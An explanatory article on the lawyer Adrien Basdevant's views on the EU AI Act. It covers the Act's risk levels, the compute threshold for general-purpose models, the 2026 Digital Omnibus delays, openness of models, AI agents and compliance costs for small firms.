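# Adrien Basdevant on the EU AI Act and European AI regulation

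## Who is Adrien Basdevant, and what does the AI Act require?

Adrien Basdevant is a technology lawyer at the Paris bar and a co-founder of the law firm Entropy. Since early 2024 he has commented on the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act bases legal duties on how dangerous a use of AI is. It bans a few uses, puts heavy obligations on others and adds no duties for most. It also has separate rules for the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, the last of which falls at the end of 2030. Basdevant's published comments on the Act are few, and only one covers the whole law.

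### Career and interests

According to *Adrien Basdevant*, a biography by the firm Entropy, he graduated in law and from the business school ESSEC, and founded his own practice, Basdevant Avocats, in 2019. It later joined with Prométhée Legal to form Entropy. He has sat on the French National Digital Council, an independent body that studies technology policy for the government, and published *L'Empire des données*, a book on data and society, in 2018. In 2022, he and the researchers Camille François and Rémi Ronfard delivered a 120-page exploratory report on the metaverse, the idea of shared immersive virtual worlds. The French ministers for the economy, culture and digital affairs had commissioned the report.

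Basdevant owes his choice of field partly to Lawrence Lessig, the American law professor known for the phrase "Code is Law". Lessig argues that software design permits and prevents conduct much as a statute does, so whoever writes the code regulates the people who use it. Basdevant came across Lessig's book *The Future of Ideas* in a library as a student and began to imagine a career litigating for digital rights, according to Entropy's *Adrien Basdevant, digital trailblazing* (2024), a portrait translated from the French magazine *Décideurs*. He has since favoured a national digital prosecutor's office, which would help courts hear more digital cases. His main article on the AI Act does not mention Lessig, so Lessig's influence is better treated as background than as a premise of Basdevant's argument.

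Basdevant also has a commercial interest in the subject. He advises AI companies on strategy and regulation and defends organisations in digital-rights cases, according to ai-PULSE's *Adrien Basdevant*, a conference biography. Entropy lists lobbying and "impact litigation" (lawsuits meant to change a practice well beyond the parties) among its services, and it sells advice on complying with the AI Act. In a profile he supplied to the legal directory Chambers, his clients are listed as startups, large companies and civil society.

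Entropy's digital-rights work includes a complaint against X, formerly Twitter, over its suspected use of sensitive personal data to target advertisements. The firm and eight civil society organisations filed it under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, according to the firm's *Media* page.

These interests partly conflict. Clients who build AI may want lighter rules, while a firm that sells compliance advice gains when companies take complicated rules seriously, and digital-rights litigation depends on strong rules. These interests may influence his views, but they don't necessarily determine them.

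### What he has published and said

The main source for Basdevant's views is his 2024 article on Entropy's website, *AI Act, what do we do now?* The other items below are shorter, have several authors, or cover related subjects.

| Date | Item | Form and extent |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January 2024 | "Artificial Intelligence: Will France Pay for Its Prudence?", Sud Radio | Broadcast debate with the essayist Antoine Buéno; title and short description |
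| 22 February 2024 | "AI Act, what do we do now?" | Article of about 1,000 words |
| May 2024 | "Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models" | Co-written paper, linked to a meeting of more than 40 specialists that Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics convened |
| 2024 | "AI and value share", at the business gathering BIG | Talk; title and one-line description |
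| 18 April 2025 | "AI Agents: Beyond the 'Buzzword,' What Are the Impacts?" | Short opinion piece; one-paragraph summary |
| 24 March 2026 | "The rise of Physical AI" | Article on robotics; one-paragraph summary |
| Undated | Interview on new generative models, B-Smart | Broadcast; one-line description |
| Undated | "Je le jure", special on generative AI, from the legal publisher Doctrine | Broadcast; short description with a quoted remark |

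Entropy's site gives only a title and a sentence or two for each of the four broadcasts and talks, with no transcripts, so it offers little evidence of what Basdevant said in them. The Sud Radio title, for instance, is a question about French prudence and doesn't include his answer. The description of "Je le jure" is a little more useful because it quotes him as saying that no technology is good or bad and that what counts is its use. This is consistent with a law that regulates uses, but he made the remark in a programme about the legal profession.

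Basdevant wrote the main article three weeks before the European Parliament voted on the Act, when the political deal was already settled. Ambassadors of the 27 member states had unanimously agreed the text on 2 February 2024, according to both Basdevant and the law firm Gide (2024). Parliament adopted it on 13 March, according to Fieldfisher, another law firm, and the final Act is dated 13 June. Basdevant correctly expected final adoption by the summer, and warned that guidelines, technical standards and about twenty pieces of secondary legislation were still to come. He could not have taken account of any of these, or of the amendments that followed in 2026.

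### How the Act works

In that article, he advises companies to start by identifying their AI systems and classifying each one by risk level, because the Act's levels apply to individual systems rather than to a company as a whole. The European Commission describes four levels.

The highest risk level covers banned practices, of which there have been nine since December 2026. One is social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or character in a way that leads to unfair treatment. The next level, high risk, includes software that sorts job applications. Before selling such a system, its developer must assess and reduce the risks, use good-quality data, document the design and make sure the system keeps logs. People must be able to oversee the system, and it must meet requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

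An AI system can count as high-risk under the Act in two ways. It may be used in a sensitive area listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education, credit or border control. Or it may be a safety component of a product covered by an EU safety law listed in Annex I, such as those on lifts and toys, if that product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The developer of a system in an Annex III area may conclude that it poses no significant risk of harm and is therefore not high-risk, but must then document that assessment and register the system in an EU database.

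The third level consists of transparency duties. For example, the provider of a chatbot must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. The Act adds no rules for the lowest level, which covers spam filters and, by the Commission's estimate, the vast majority of AI systems in the EU.

The Act covers general-purpose AI models in a separate chapter. It distinguishes models, such as large language models, from systems, such as the chatbots or recruitment tools that companies build on them. The four levels apply to systems. Developers of general-purpose models have duties regardless of what their customers do with the models. They must prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The most capable models, which the Act identifies partly by training compute, count as posing "systemic risk". Their developers must also address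 risks of large-scale harm, including help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

The AI Act places most duties on providers, who develop a system or model and put it on the market, and fewer on deployers, who use a system in their work. If an employer sorts CVs with a tool sold by a software company, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. According to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026), the law also applies to companies outside the EU if they place AI on the EU market or if people in the EU use the output.

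Several authorities enforce the AI Act. The Commission's AI Office supervises the providers of all general-purpose models, a wider remit than Basdevant described in 2024, when he mentioned only models posing systemic risk. It also supervises many systems whose provider built the underlying model, and AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees those of the EU's own institutions. The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines.

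The maximum fine, which applies only to banned practices, is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to EY's summary. The European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026) gives a limit of €15 million or 3% for breaches of the transparency rules, and Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the same limit for providers of general-purpose models. Large companies face the higher of the two figures, so a group with a turnover of €2 billion risks up to €60 million for a transparency breach and €140 million for a banned practice. Small firms face the lower figure.

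### The timetable in December 2026

Basdevant told his readers to expect the rules to take effect during 2025 and 2026. Much of the Act kept to that schedule, but the high-risk rules did not. In July 2026 the EU changed their dates through an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The dates in the table come from that law and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, except that the date for older general-purpose models comes from the website artificialintelligenceact.eu and the last date comes from the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

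| Date | What applies | Effect of the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force | None |
| 2 February 2025 | First eight bans; staff training in AI ("AI literacy") | Training duty softened in 2026 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models | Date unchanged |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement begins | High-risk rules removed from this date |
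| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI output by generative systems already on the market before August | Both added |
| 2 August 2027 | General-purpose models marketed before August 2025 must comply; each country needs a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for testing AI | Sandboxes postponed by a year |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III | Postponed by 16 months |
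| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in the products under Annex I | Postponed by a year |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply | Date unchanged |
| 31 December 2030 | AI components of certain large EU databases must comply | Date unchanged |

The high-risk systems that Basdevant singled out, including CV sorting and exam scoring, are therefore not yet subject to the Act's main high-risk duties. The EU says it delayed these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Omnibus also clarified a grace period that makes the new dates more important than they seem. If a provider lawfully sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A recruitment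 tool launched in November 2027 could be sold this way for years.

Several changes narrowed the Act or lightened its requirements. Employers must take measures to support AI literacy among staff, but they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it or guarantee any individual's level. AI that serves only convenience or performance does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Small mid-cap companies, which have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized firm, get simplified documentation and the lower cap on most fines.

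The Omnibus moved the detailed requirements for machinery from the AI Act to the EU's machinery law. The Commission has to add equivalent protections to that law that apply by 2 August 2028. Basdevant's article on robotics came out in March 2026, before the legislators reached their agreement on 7 May.

The amendments tightened other parts of the law. The new ban covers tools designed to produce the prohibited images. It also covers a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has no reasonable safeguards. The AI Office gained exclusive authority over more systems, with powers to inspect business premises and impose periodic penalties on companies that refuse to cooperate. The four risk levels and the core duties of general-purpose model providers did not change.

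A second proposal with nearly the same name, the Digital Omnibus, would amend eight EU digital laws, including the GDPR. Negotiations on it were expected to run well into 2027, according to an analysis Mondaq published in mid-2026.

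## Why does he object to the rules for general-purpose models?

Basdevant's main criticism of the AI Act concerns its chapter on general-purpose models. He set out the objection in a few sentences of his February 2024 article, and it has four steps:

1. The Act's basic principle is to regulate uses according to their risks, and not the technology itself.
2. The rules for general-purpose models break this principle, because they rely on technical criteria such as the number of "floating point operations per second".
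3. Lawmakers wrote these rules in a panic over the sudden growth of ChatGPT, without first carrying out an impact assessment, a study of a law's likely costs and benefits.
4. Computing speed may be a poor legal criterion, partly because it ignores the conditions in which microprocessors operate.

He was tentative about much of this. He asked whether the criterion was "a bad idea, a flop?" and wrote that only time would tell whether the EU had rushed. He attributed the fourth point to "many experts" but named none. He also praised the EU for setting binding standards instead of settling for codes of conduct, and he did not say that these models should go unregulated.

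### How far the Act departs from regulating uses

The first two steps are largely accurate. For example, Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose model to adopt a copyright policy even if no customer uses the model for anything risky. But computing power matters less than Basdevant suggested. A model counts as general-purpose if it was trained at large scale and can competently perform many different tasks. The Act's compute threshold affects only the extra duties on models with systemic risk. The table below draws on Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) and inno3's *Open Source et IA*, an analysis by a French consultancy.

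| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model without systemic risk | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, if the developer is outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
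| Model testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

Even for systemic risk, the legal test is what a model can do. Article 51 covers models with "high impact capabilities", and presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). Developers may contest that presumption with evidence about the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). inno3 counts about a dozen companies worldwide that have trained models above the threshold.

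The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. Some of the criteria, listed in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, are technical, such as the number of parameters, the size of the dataset and the types of input. Others relate more to use, and the European Commission mentions the number of users and the model's access to tools. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), an external study published by the Commission's research centre, examines a model's reach as a sign of that risk. Basdevant's article leaves out both the presumption and these other criteria.

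### Whether ChatGPT prompted the rules

The third step is partly right. The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models. The Council, which represents the member states, added "general-purpose" systems in amendments of November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on the last day of that month, so its popularity can't explain why the Council first added them.

But the rules Basdevant criticised came later. Parliament voted for duties on model developers in June 2023, and negotiators added the chapter now in the Act at the end of that year. By then ChatGPT was a major influence, as inno3 also says.

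He is right about the impact assessment. It accompanied the Commission's 2021 proposal, which didn't contain these rules, so it could not have measured their effects. This criticism concerns how the EU made the law and doesn't show that the rules are harmful, but it does make it harder for their defenders to show that the benefits justify the costs.

### Speed and total computation

Basdevant mistakenly described the criterion as a number of operations per second, which is a speed. The Act counts the total operations used in training, however long the training takes. Entropy also published the article in French, so a translator may have introduced the error, but the English text repeats it four sentences later with the phrase "computational speed". Three months later, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) gave the threshold correctly.

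Suppose a machine performs 10^18 operations a second. It needs 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to reach the threshold of 10^25 operations. A machine ten times as fast needs about 12 days. The total is the same, so the Act treats models trained on either machine alike. Training speed by itself doesn't determine whether a model crosses the threshold. This greatly weakens the complaint about microprocessors, because chips that overheat or wait for data slow training but barely change the number of operations it requires.

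Developers commonly estimate the total for a language model with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. For each token, training uses roughly two operations per parameter to process the token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, which gives the 6.

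Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on the same amount of text takes 1.8 × 10^25, which is above it. With 15 trillion tokens, the dividing line is at about 111 billion parameters. But the 70-billion-parameter model would also cross the threshold if its developer used 24 trillion tokens, so crossing it depends on the amount of training text as well as the model's size.

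The formula covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. The Act's threshold applies to total training compute, so a model that is under it after pretraining can still exceed it later.

### Compute as a measure of capability

A fixed compute threshold becomes less informative over time because better training methods let developers get more capability from the same amount of compute. Basdevant didn't make this argument, but recent evidence supports it, and it is a better argument against the threshold than the one about speed.

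*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, set a threshold of 10^26 operations, which would have missed most of these models. The EU's threshold of 10^25 probably still covers many of them, although an upper limit of 10^26 doesn't show how many exceed 10^25.

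In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another user replied that the word "most" does not rule out Anthropic's strongest models having used more.

The kind of training matters too. Progress on a broad index of AI capabilities sped up by about 90% in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The speedup roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and with a greater focus on reinforcement learning. Two models with the same total compute may therefore differ considerably in ability, depending on how their developers used it.

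The alternatives to compute also have problems. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, and although Kaplan considers it an excellent research tool, he sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Compute has a practical advantage for regulators because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test for capabilities.

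The EU's legislators expected the threshold to become outdated. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, an explanatory passage of the Act, describes it as an initial threshold that should be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve and supplemented with benchmarks of capability. The Commission can make these changes without a new law. The European Commission's *Article 51*, in the consolidated text of July 2026, still gives 10^25. Basdevant's doubt about compute as a criterion therefore still applies, though for a different reason from the one he gave. It also matters less than he implied, because the Commission can designate models below the threshold and developers of models above it can contest their status.

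### The dispute over regulating models at all

Basdevant's first step, that the law should regulate uses, was already a familiar position in France when he wrote. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French model developer Mistral AI, had argued for it in November 2023, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2023). Mensch compared a language model to an engine and to the programming language C. People can write malware in C, but governments respond by banning malware and strengthening networks rather than regulating C. In his view, language models are more abstract tools for programming computers, and "nothing in their behaviour justifies a change in the regulatory framework". Mensch had a direct interest in the outcome, because Mistral would have to comply with any rules for models.

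Later that month, fourteen AI specialists, including the Canadian deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the French roboticist Raja Chatila, made the opposite case in *Le Monde*. They were responding to a push by France, Germany and Italy to replace binding rules for model developers with a voluntary code. *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l'intelligence artificielle* (Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe, 2023) argues that such models are notoriously unreliable and that even their designers don't understand exactly how they work. Many other companies build products on them. If the law regulated only those products, European manufacturers, rather than the models' developers, would be responsible for defects in the models.

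The signatories therefore wanted developers to supply documentation that other companies could rely on, and wanted independent experts to test the models before release and regularly afterwards. They also expected compliance to mark Europe's own model developers as trustworthy.

Mensch's comparison works better for misuse than for defects. A criminal who writes malware in C is to blame for it, and the language worked as specified. But if a company builds a CV-sorting tool on someone else's model and the model treats certain names unfairly, the company may be unable to find out why, because only the developer knows how it trained the model. Regulating the use of the tool would not give the company that information, which is a good reason for the duty to inform companies that build on a model, whatever one thinks of the compute threshold.

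Basdevant shares Mensch's premise about uses, but his praise for binding standards over codes of conduct puts him closer to Bengio and colleagues on the form of regulation. He has not said which duties on model developers he would remove. The final Act made the duties binding, as the signatories wanted, but requires risk testing only for models with systemic risk.

### Models, systems and degrees of openness

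The May 2024 openness paper gives some technical support to his preference for regulating uses. Basdevant wrote it with fifteen others, including Yann LeCun of Meta and the researcher Sayash Kapoor, so it is weaker evidence of his own opinions than the article. It describes what "open" can mean for AI and doesn't propose changes to the Act.

Basdevant and colleagues separate models from systems, as the Act does. A model consists of datasets, code and weights (the parameter values that training produces). A system adds components such as a user interface, standing instructions to the model and content filters, and it runs on chips and other infrastructure. Each component also has attributes: its documentation, safeguards and licence.

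They conclude that examining models alone can't ensure safety, because safety also depends on where and how people use a system. A model lacks the context to tell whether a request is part of an attempt at misuse. Developers who build a system can add safeguards that the model lacks, but can also create new risks. The authors allow exceptions for inherently risky content, such as AI-generated intimate images of people who haven't consented. This is an argument against relying only on rules for models, not against having any, and the Act regulates systems as well.

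The paper reviews three approaches to openness: a gradient, a score and a simple division between open and closed. It favours a descriptive framework in which developers can release each component more or less openly. One company might publish only the weights, while another also publishes the training data and code. Different releases serve different purposes. For instance, access to training data helps researchers study bias, while access to weights lets developers adapt a model to a new language.

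The Act's open-source exemption instead treats a model as either open or not. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free licence that allows anyone to access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The developer doesn't have to publish the training data, so a model can count as open even if outsiders can't reproduce it. Developers that qualify are exempt from the documentation duties and from appointing an EU representative, but still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Models with systemic risk don't qualify.

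Charging money can also end the exemption. According to inno3, putting a model on a public repository does not count as commercial use, but selling access to the model or related services may. Inno3 considers the exemption hastily designed because it borrows ideas from software licences that don't fit AI well. That supports Basdevant's suspicion that the EU rushed this chapter. A gradient would describe openness better but be harder to turn into law, since a developer needs to know whether a duty applies.

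Paris and Rismani (2025) argue in *When Openness Fails* that even a detailed list of components may not be enough to show how open a model is. For example, a licence may permit anyone to modify a model, but this means little to people who can't afford the computing power. Paris and Rismani would judge openness by who will reuse a system, for what purpose and under what conditions. Basdevant and colleagues say something similar about safety.

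### AI agents

By April 2025 Basdevant had turned to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as sending messages or operating other software. According to the summary in Entropy's *All articles*, he thought foundation models were becoming a commodity and attention was moving to the applications built on them. Agents could challenge legal principles on who may act for someone else, who answers for errors and how decisions are audited. Entropy's *AI Agents* (2025) lists traceability, validation of decisions and human control as essential safeguards. It also describes classifying agents under the AI Act as a challenge, "between general purpose models and high-risk systems".

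Official guidance has since answered part of this. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act has no separate category for agents, but its existing definitions cover them. An agent is an AI system and typically contains a general-purpose model, so both sets of rules can apply at once, which makes "between" slightly misleading. If a software company sells an agent for screening job applicants, the developer of the underlying model has the duties of a model provider, and the software company will have the duties of a high-risk provider once those take effect. An agent that books restaurants would not normally be high-risk.

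General-purpose agents are harder to classify because high-risk status depends largely on the intended use. Suppose an employer uses an agent sold for ordinary office work to rank job applicants. Under Article 25, a company that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The employer could then be responsible for documentation and testing that it has little ability to carry out. Bengio and colleagues raised a similar problem about models.

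Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, said in April 2026 that the Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*). According to AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI also applies to agents. The notice must appear at the start of the first interaction, unless the use of AI is obvious. The duty does not cover agents that communicate only with other machines.

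A model's autonomy and use of tools can decide whether the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk, so a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations could face the heavier duties because of what it can do as an agent. The rule still applies to models, but autonomy and tool use track the danger more closely than compute does.

Some researchers doubt that the existing rules are adequate. The EU wrote the Act before agents were widely used and faces significant obstacles in governing them, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026). The European Commission calls its own views on agents preliminary and has invited bids for work on evaluating their safety and security.

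## Does he think the Act is too restrictive?

Basdevant does not call the AI Act too restrictive in his 2024 article, his main published comment on the law. He approves of its binding form, has doubts about the chapter on general-purpose models, and treats the rest as work a company can organise. He recommends an AI governance committee, training for developers and other staff, and a file on each system that covers its design and risks. He also advises employers against banning AI tools internally. He writes that they should start from what the business needs and set up a process for each use.

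The article does contain worries about innovation, but he attributes some of them to other people, so it is easy to misquote him.

| Point in the article | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| The EU deserves credit for setting binding standards | Basdevant |
| The balance between regulation and innovation is delicate | Basdevant |
| The EU may have rushed to regulate some of the most innovative models | Left open: "only time will tell" |
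| The Act is an opportunity to build trust, not a set of constraints | The EU, as he reports it |
| The criteria for general-purpose models could penalise European companies | "Other commentators" |
| Paperwork is a harder obstacle for companies with less money and fewer staff | Unclear |

He states the point about paperwork as a fact, but directly after the sentence about other commentators, so he may still be reporting their view.

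He reports that the commentators object to using computing power as a legal criterion. But that criterion spares small companies, since few can afford to train a model with 10^25 operations. Paperwork is a more serious problem for them, and much of it comes from the high-risk rules, which will apply to both a large software company and a start-up that sells a recruitment tool.

He may answer this more fully in his broadcasts and talks, but the written descriptions of them don't include his arguments. Entropy invites the public to watch the Sud Radio debate, the B-Smart interview and the BIG talk without summarising his case. ai-PULSE advertises *Mastering the AI Act* as a session for entrepreneurs on how to "navigate compliance while driving innovation", but that is the organiser's wording.

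### The French debate when he wrote

His praise for binding standards put him at odds with the position the French government had taken three months earlier. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, according to Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Developers would have had to write model cards explaining how a model works, what it can do and what its limits are. A governance body could have checked the cards. There would have been no sanctions at first, but the three governments were willing to consider them later if developers broke the code.

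Like Basdevant, the governments started from the premise that the risks lie in how people apply AI. At a start-up event that month, President Emmanuel Macron said the law should "regulate the uses, rather than the technologies themselves", according to Manila Bulletin's *France's Macron warns against 'punitive' AI regulation* (2023).

Macron's other argument was about competition. On 11 December, days after negotiators agreed on the Act, he warned in Toulouse that Europe could end up regulating "things that we no longer produce or invent", according to Brussels Signal's *EU's AI regulation framework 'not a good idea', Macron says* (2023). He said Europe was far behind China and the United States, and noted that British companies would not face the same restrictions. He added that the EU would have to reconsider the rules if it lost leading companies because of them.

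This argument is only partly right, because a British or American developer must follow the same rules when serving European customers. But a foreign company can launch at home first and delay its European release, while a French start-up usually needs its home market from the beginning. France also backed the Act's final text in February 2024.

French companies disagreed about what they wanted. Arthur Mensch of Mistral opposed any special rules for models. Start-up associations took a more moderate line after the European Parliament's vote of June 2023. In France Digitale's *For an AI Act promoting responsible AI Innovation in Europe* (2023), they asked for a law that protects users and lets start-ups innovate and compete globally.

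The economist Rémi Bourgeot took a view close to Basdevant's in *Will the AI Act help or hinder Europe's catch-up*, an interview with the French research institute IRIS. Bourgeot had little doubt that regulation was needed, but thought the urgent additions on generative AI had raised fears for Europe.

Members of the French parliament wanted both safeguards and more support for innovation. In March 2023 the upper house, the Sénat, said in a report that some duties in the Commission's first draft could not be applied because of the nature of AI technology. It also called for more support for supervised experiments, in which companies may depart from the usual rules.

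Eight days before Basdevant's article, two members of the lower house, Pradal and Rambaud (2024), published *Les défis de l'intelligence artificielle générative*. They list the risks of too much caution, including holding back new companies and governments' own use of AI, as well as the risk of a race to the bottom in which some countries become "data havens". As protections, they discuss updating criminal law to deal with deepfakes and reforming group lawsuits to give users more power against AI developers.

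Pradal and Rambaud also found that companies were thinking much further ahead than public administrations. Apart from the CNIL, the public bodies they consulted showed little enthusiasm and gave rather conventional answers. This complicates Basdevant's advice that business leaders approach regulators early and tell them what works in practice, because early consultation helps only if the regulator has the staff and interest to use it.

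Other critics thought the Act was too weak. A critique on the constitutional law website Verfassungsblog (2024), published two weeks before Basdevant's article, focused on the duties of deployers. Parliament had wanted deployers of high-risk systems to assess and reduce the effects on people's fundamental rights, with particular attention to marginalised groups. Negotiators narrowed the duty to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers using AI for a few other purposes, such as credit scoring.

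An ordinary private employer that sorts CVs with AI therefore doesn't have to carry out this assessment. Basdevant lists CV sorting among the uses that need special attention, but he doesn't discuss this gap. The gap should matter to anyone who wants the law to regulate uses, because the employer decides how to use the tool and how much weight to give its scores.

### What compliance costs small firms

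The best-known cost estimates come from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which put the cost of meeting the high-risk requirements at about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system costing €170,000, or roughly 4%. Verification would add another €3,000 to €7,500. The Act also requires high-risk providers to have a quality management system, meaning a set of internal procedures. The study behind the assessment estimated that a company without one would spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting it up and about €71,000 a year maintaining it.

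These figures support the worry about small firms, because a quality management system is largely a fixed cost. Even the lower figure of €193,000 is 19% of annual turnover for a company with sales of €1 million, compared with about 0.02% for one with sales of €1 billion.

But the higher figure applies to few companies. Most AI systems are not high-risk, and a manufacturer of medical devices, for example, usually has a quality management system already. The estimates are also forecasts, since nobody can measure what full compliance costs until the main high-risk duties apply in December 2027. The assessment has no figures for the later rules on general-purpose models, an omission Basdevant complained about.

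Other evidence is indirect. Charistakis (2025) proposes to assess whether the Act holds back the European economy by looking at earlier regulations, economic forecasts, companies' perceptions of the law and approaches outside Europe. Companies' perceptions need particular care because companies that expect to comply have a reason to emphasise the cost.

The Act gives small firms some relief. They can use a simplified form for technical documentation, pay lower fees for conformity assessments and face a lower cap on fines. They also get priority access to regulatory sandboxes, normally free of charge. Every provider may scale its quality management system to the size of its organisation.

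This makes compliance cheaper but doesn't exempt anyone. A start-up with two employees that sells a recruitment tool will still have to manage risks, check its data and document the design. Member states have until August 2027 to set up the sandboxes, four months before the rules for recruitment tools take effect. A small company in a country that waits until then will have little time to test its product under supervision.

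### The dispute over delay and simplification

The argument about cost resumed when the Commission proposed the amendments that became the Digital Omnibus on AI. In the French version published by the Sénat, the Commission says it is committed to lightening the regulatory burden while maintaining the highest standards. Critics of the Act thought a lighter burden was overdue, while its defenders doubted that the EU could achieve both aims.

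Horizons (2025), the party of former French prime minister Édouard Philippe, blamed excessive regulation for obstructing breakthrough innovation and leaving Europe well behind the United States and China. But the party also noted in the same passage that Europe lacks America's venture capital system and network of institutional investors. A shortage of capital would hold back European AI companies even without the Act. Most of the Act's duties had not yet taken effect in 2025, so they can explain little of the gap, although some companies may have held back in anticipation.

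A later report from the French Senate's business delegation also points to problems other than the Act. Michallet and Garnier (2026), in *L'entreprise 5.0*, report that the use of AI by small French firms almost doubled between 2024 and 2025, while 32% had no plans to use it soon. They call the lack of training France's weak point. They also want a sovereign strategic fund, so that Europe doesn't lose its future AI champions. Their three-page summary doesn't mention the AI Act, though later in the report they discuss the Act's staggered timetable and describe public regulation of AI in France as particularly complex.

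Defenders of the Act argue that loosening it has drawbacks too. Barichella (2025), in a paper for the Institut Jacques Delors, calls the law an imperfect but genuine attempt by democratic institutions to regain control of the sector. Csernatoni (2025), in *The EU's AI Power Play*, warns that deregulation could weaken democratic oversight and the EU's credibility in setting international norms. She would strengthen Europe's position through investment and its own digital infrastructure.

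In Axios' *Inside Europe's AI playbook* (2026), Magnus Brunner, the EU commissioner for internal affairs, rejected the charge that EU regulation stifles innovation. He said the Act provides the guardrails needed for trust, and contrasted it with the fragmented rules of the American states. A single law can save money for a company that sells in many member states. But stable rules were supposed to be part of Europe's appeal to investors, and the EU changed the Act's dates three months after the interview.

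Basdevant is not known to have taken a position on the delay. In his article, he warned that technical standards were still missing, which supports a postponement. But he also valued binding obligations over voluntary ones, and companies can treat most of the high-risk requirements as voluntary until the new dates arrive.

### Support for stronger rules

Outside the debate on the Act, Basdevant has supported tougher regulation of large technology companies. In September 2024 he signed an appeal in *Le Monde* for "algorithmic pluralism", which would give users and outside companies more control over what social networks show. AI Forensics' *For Algorithmic Pluralism!* (2024) lists him as a signatory alongside dozens of public figures, companies and associations.

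The signatories argue that the dominant platforms no longer innovate for the common good and block others from doing so. "To have an open and free market, we need a push", they write. They say users should be able to configure their own recommendation and moderation systems, and other companies should be able to offer additional features on the networks. They compare this with the opening of telecommunications, where regulators made the operators deal with competitors.

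They want similar rules for generative AI, including duties to share information, work with competing services and not discriminate between them. They also call for a fair valuation of what artists, creators and businesses contribute to the value AI companies create.

In this view, regulation can produce innovation by letting new companies enter a market that a few large ones control. This differs from the usual French argument that each new rule reduces innovation. It also complicates Basdevant's preference for regulating uses, since the proposed duties would apply to providers of generative AI whatever their customers did with it. The two positions are compatible if the duties are meant to address market power rather than the danger of a model. But he hasn't explained how he reconciles them, and he may not agree with every line of the joint appeal he signed.

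His firm's complaint against X is a more concrete example. Entropy and eight civil society organisations filed it on 14 July 2025 with the authorities that enforce the Digital Services Act in France, Germany and the Netherlands, according to EDRi's *Civil society files joint DSA complaint against X for targeting people* (2025). Reuters' *X hit by complaints to EU over user data and targeted advertising* (2025) reports that it also went to the European Commission.

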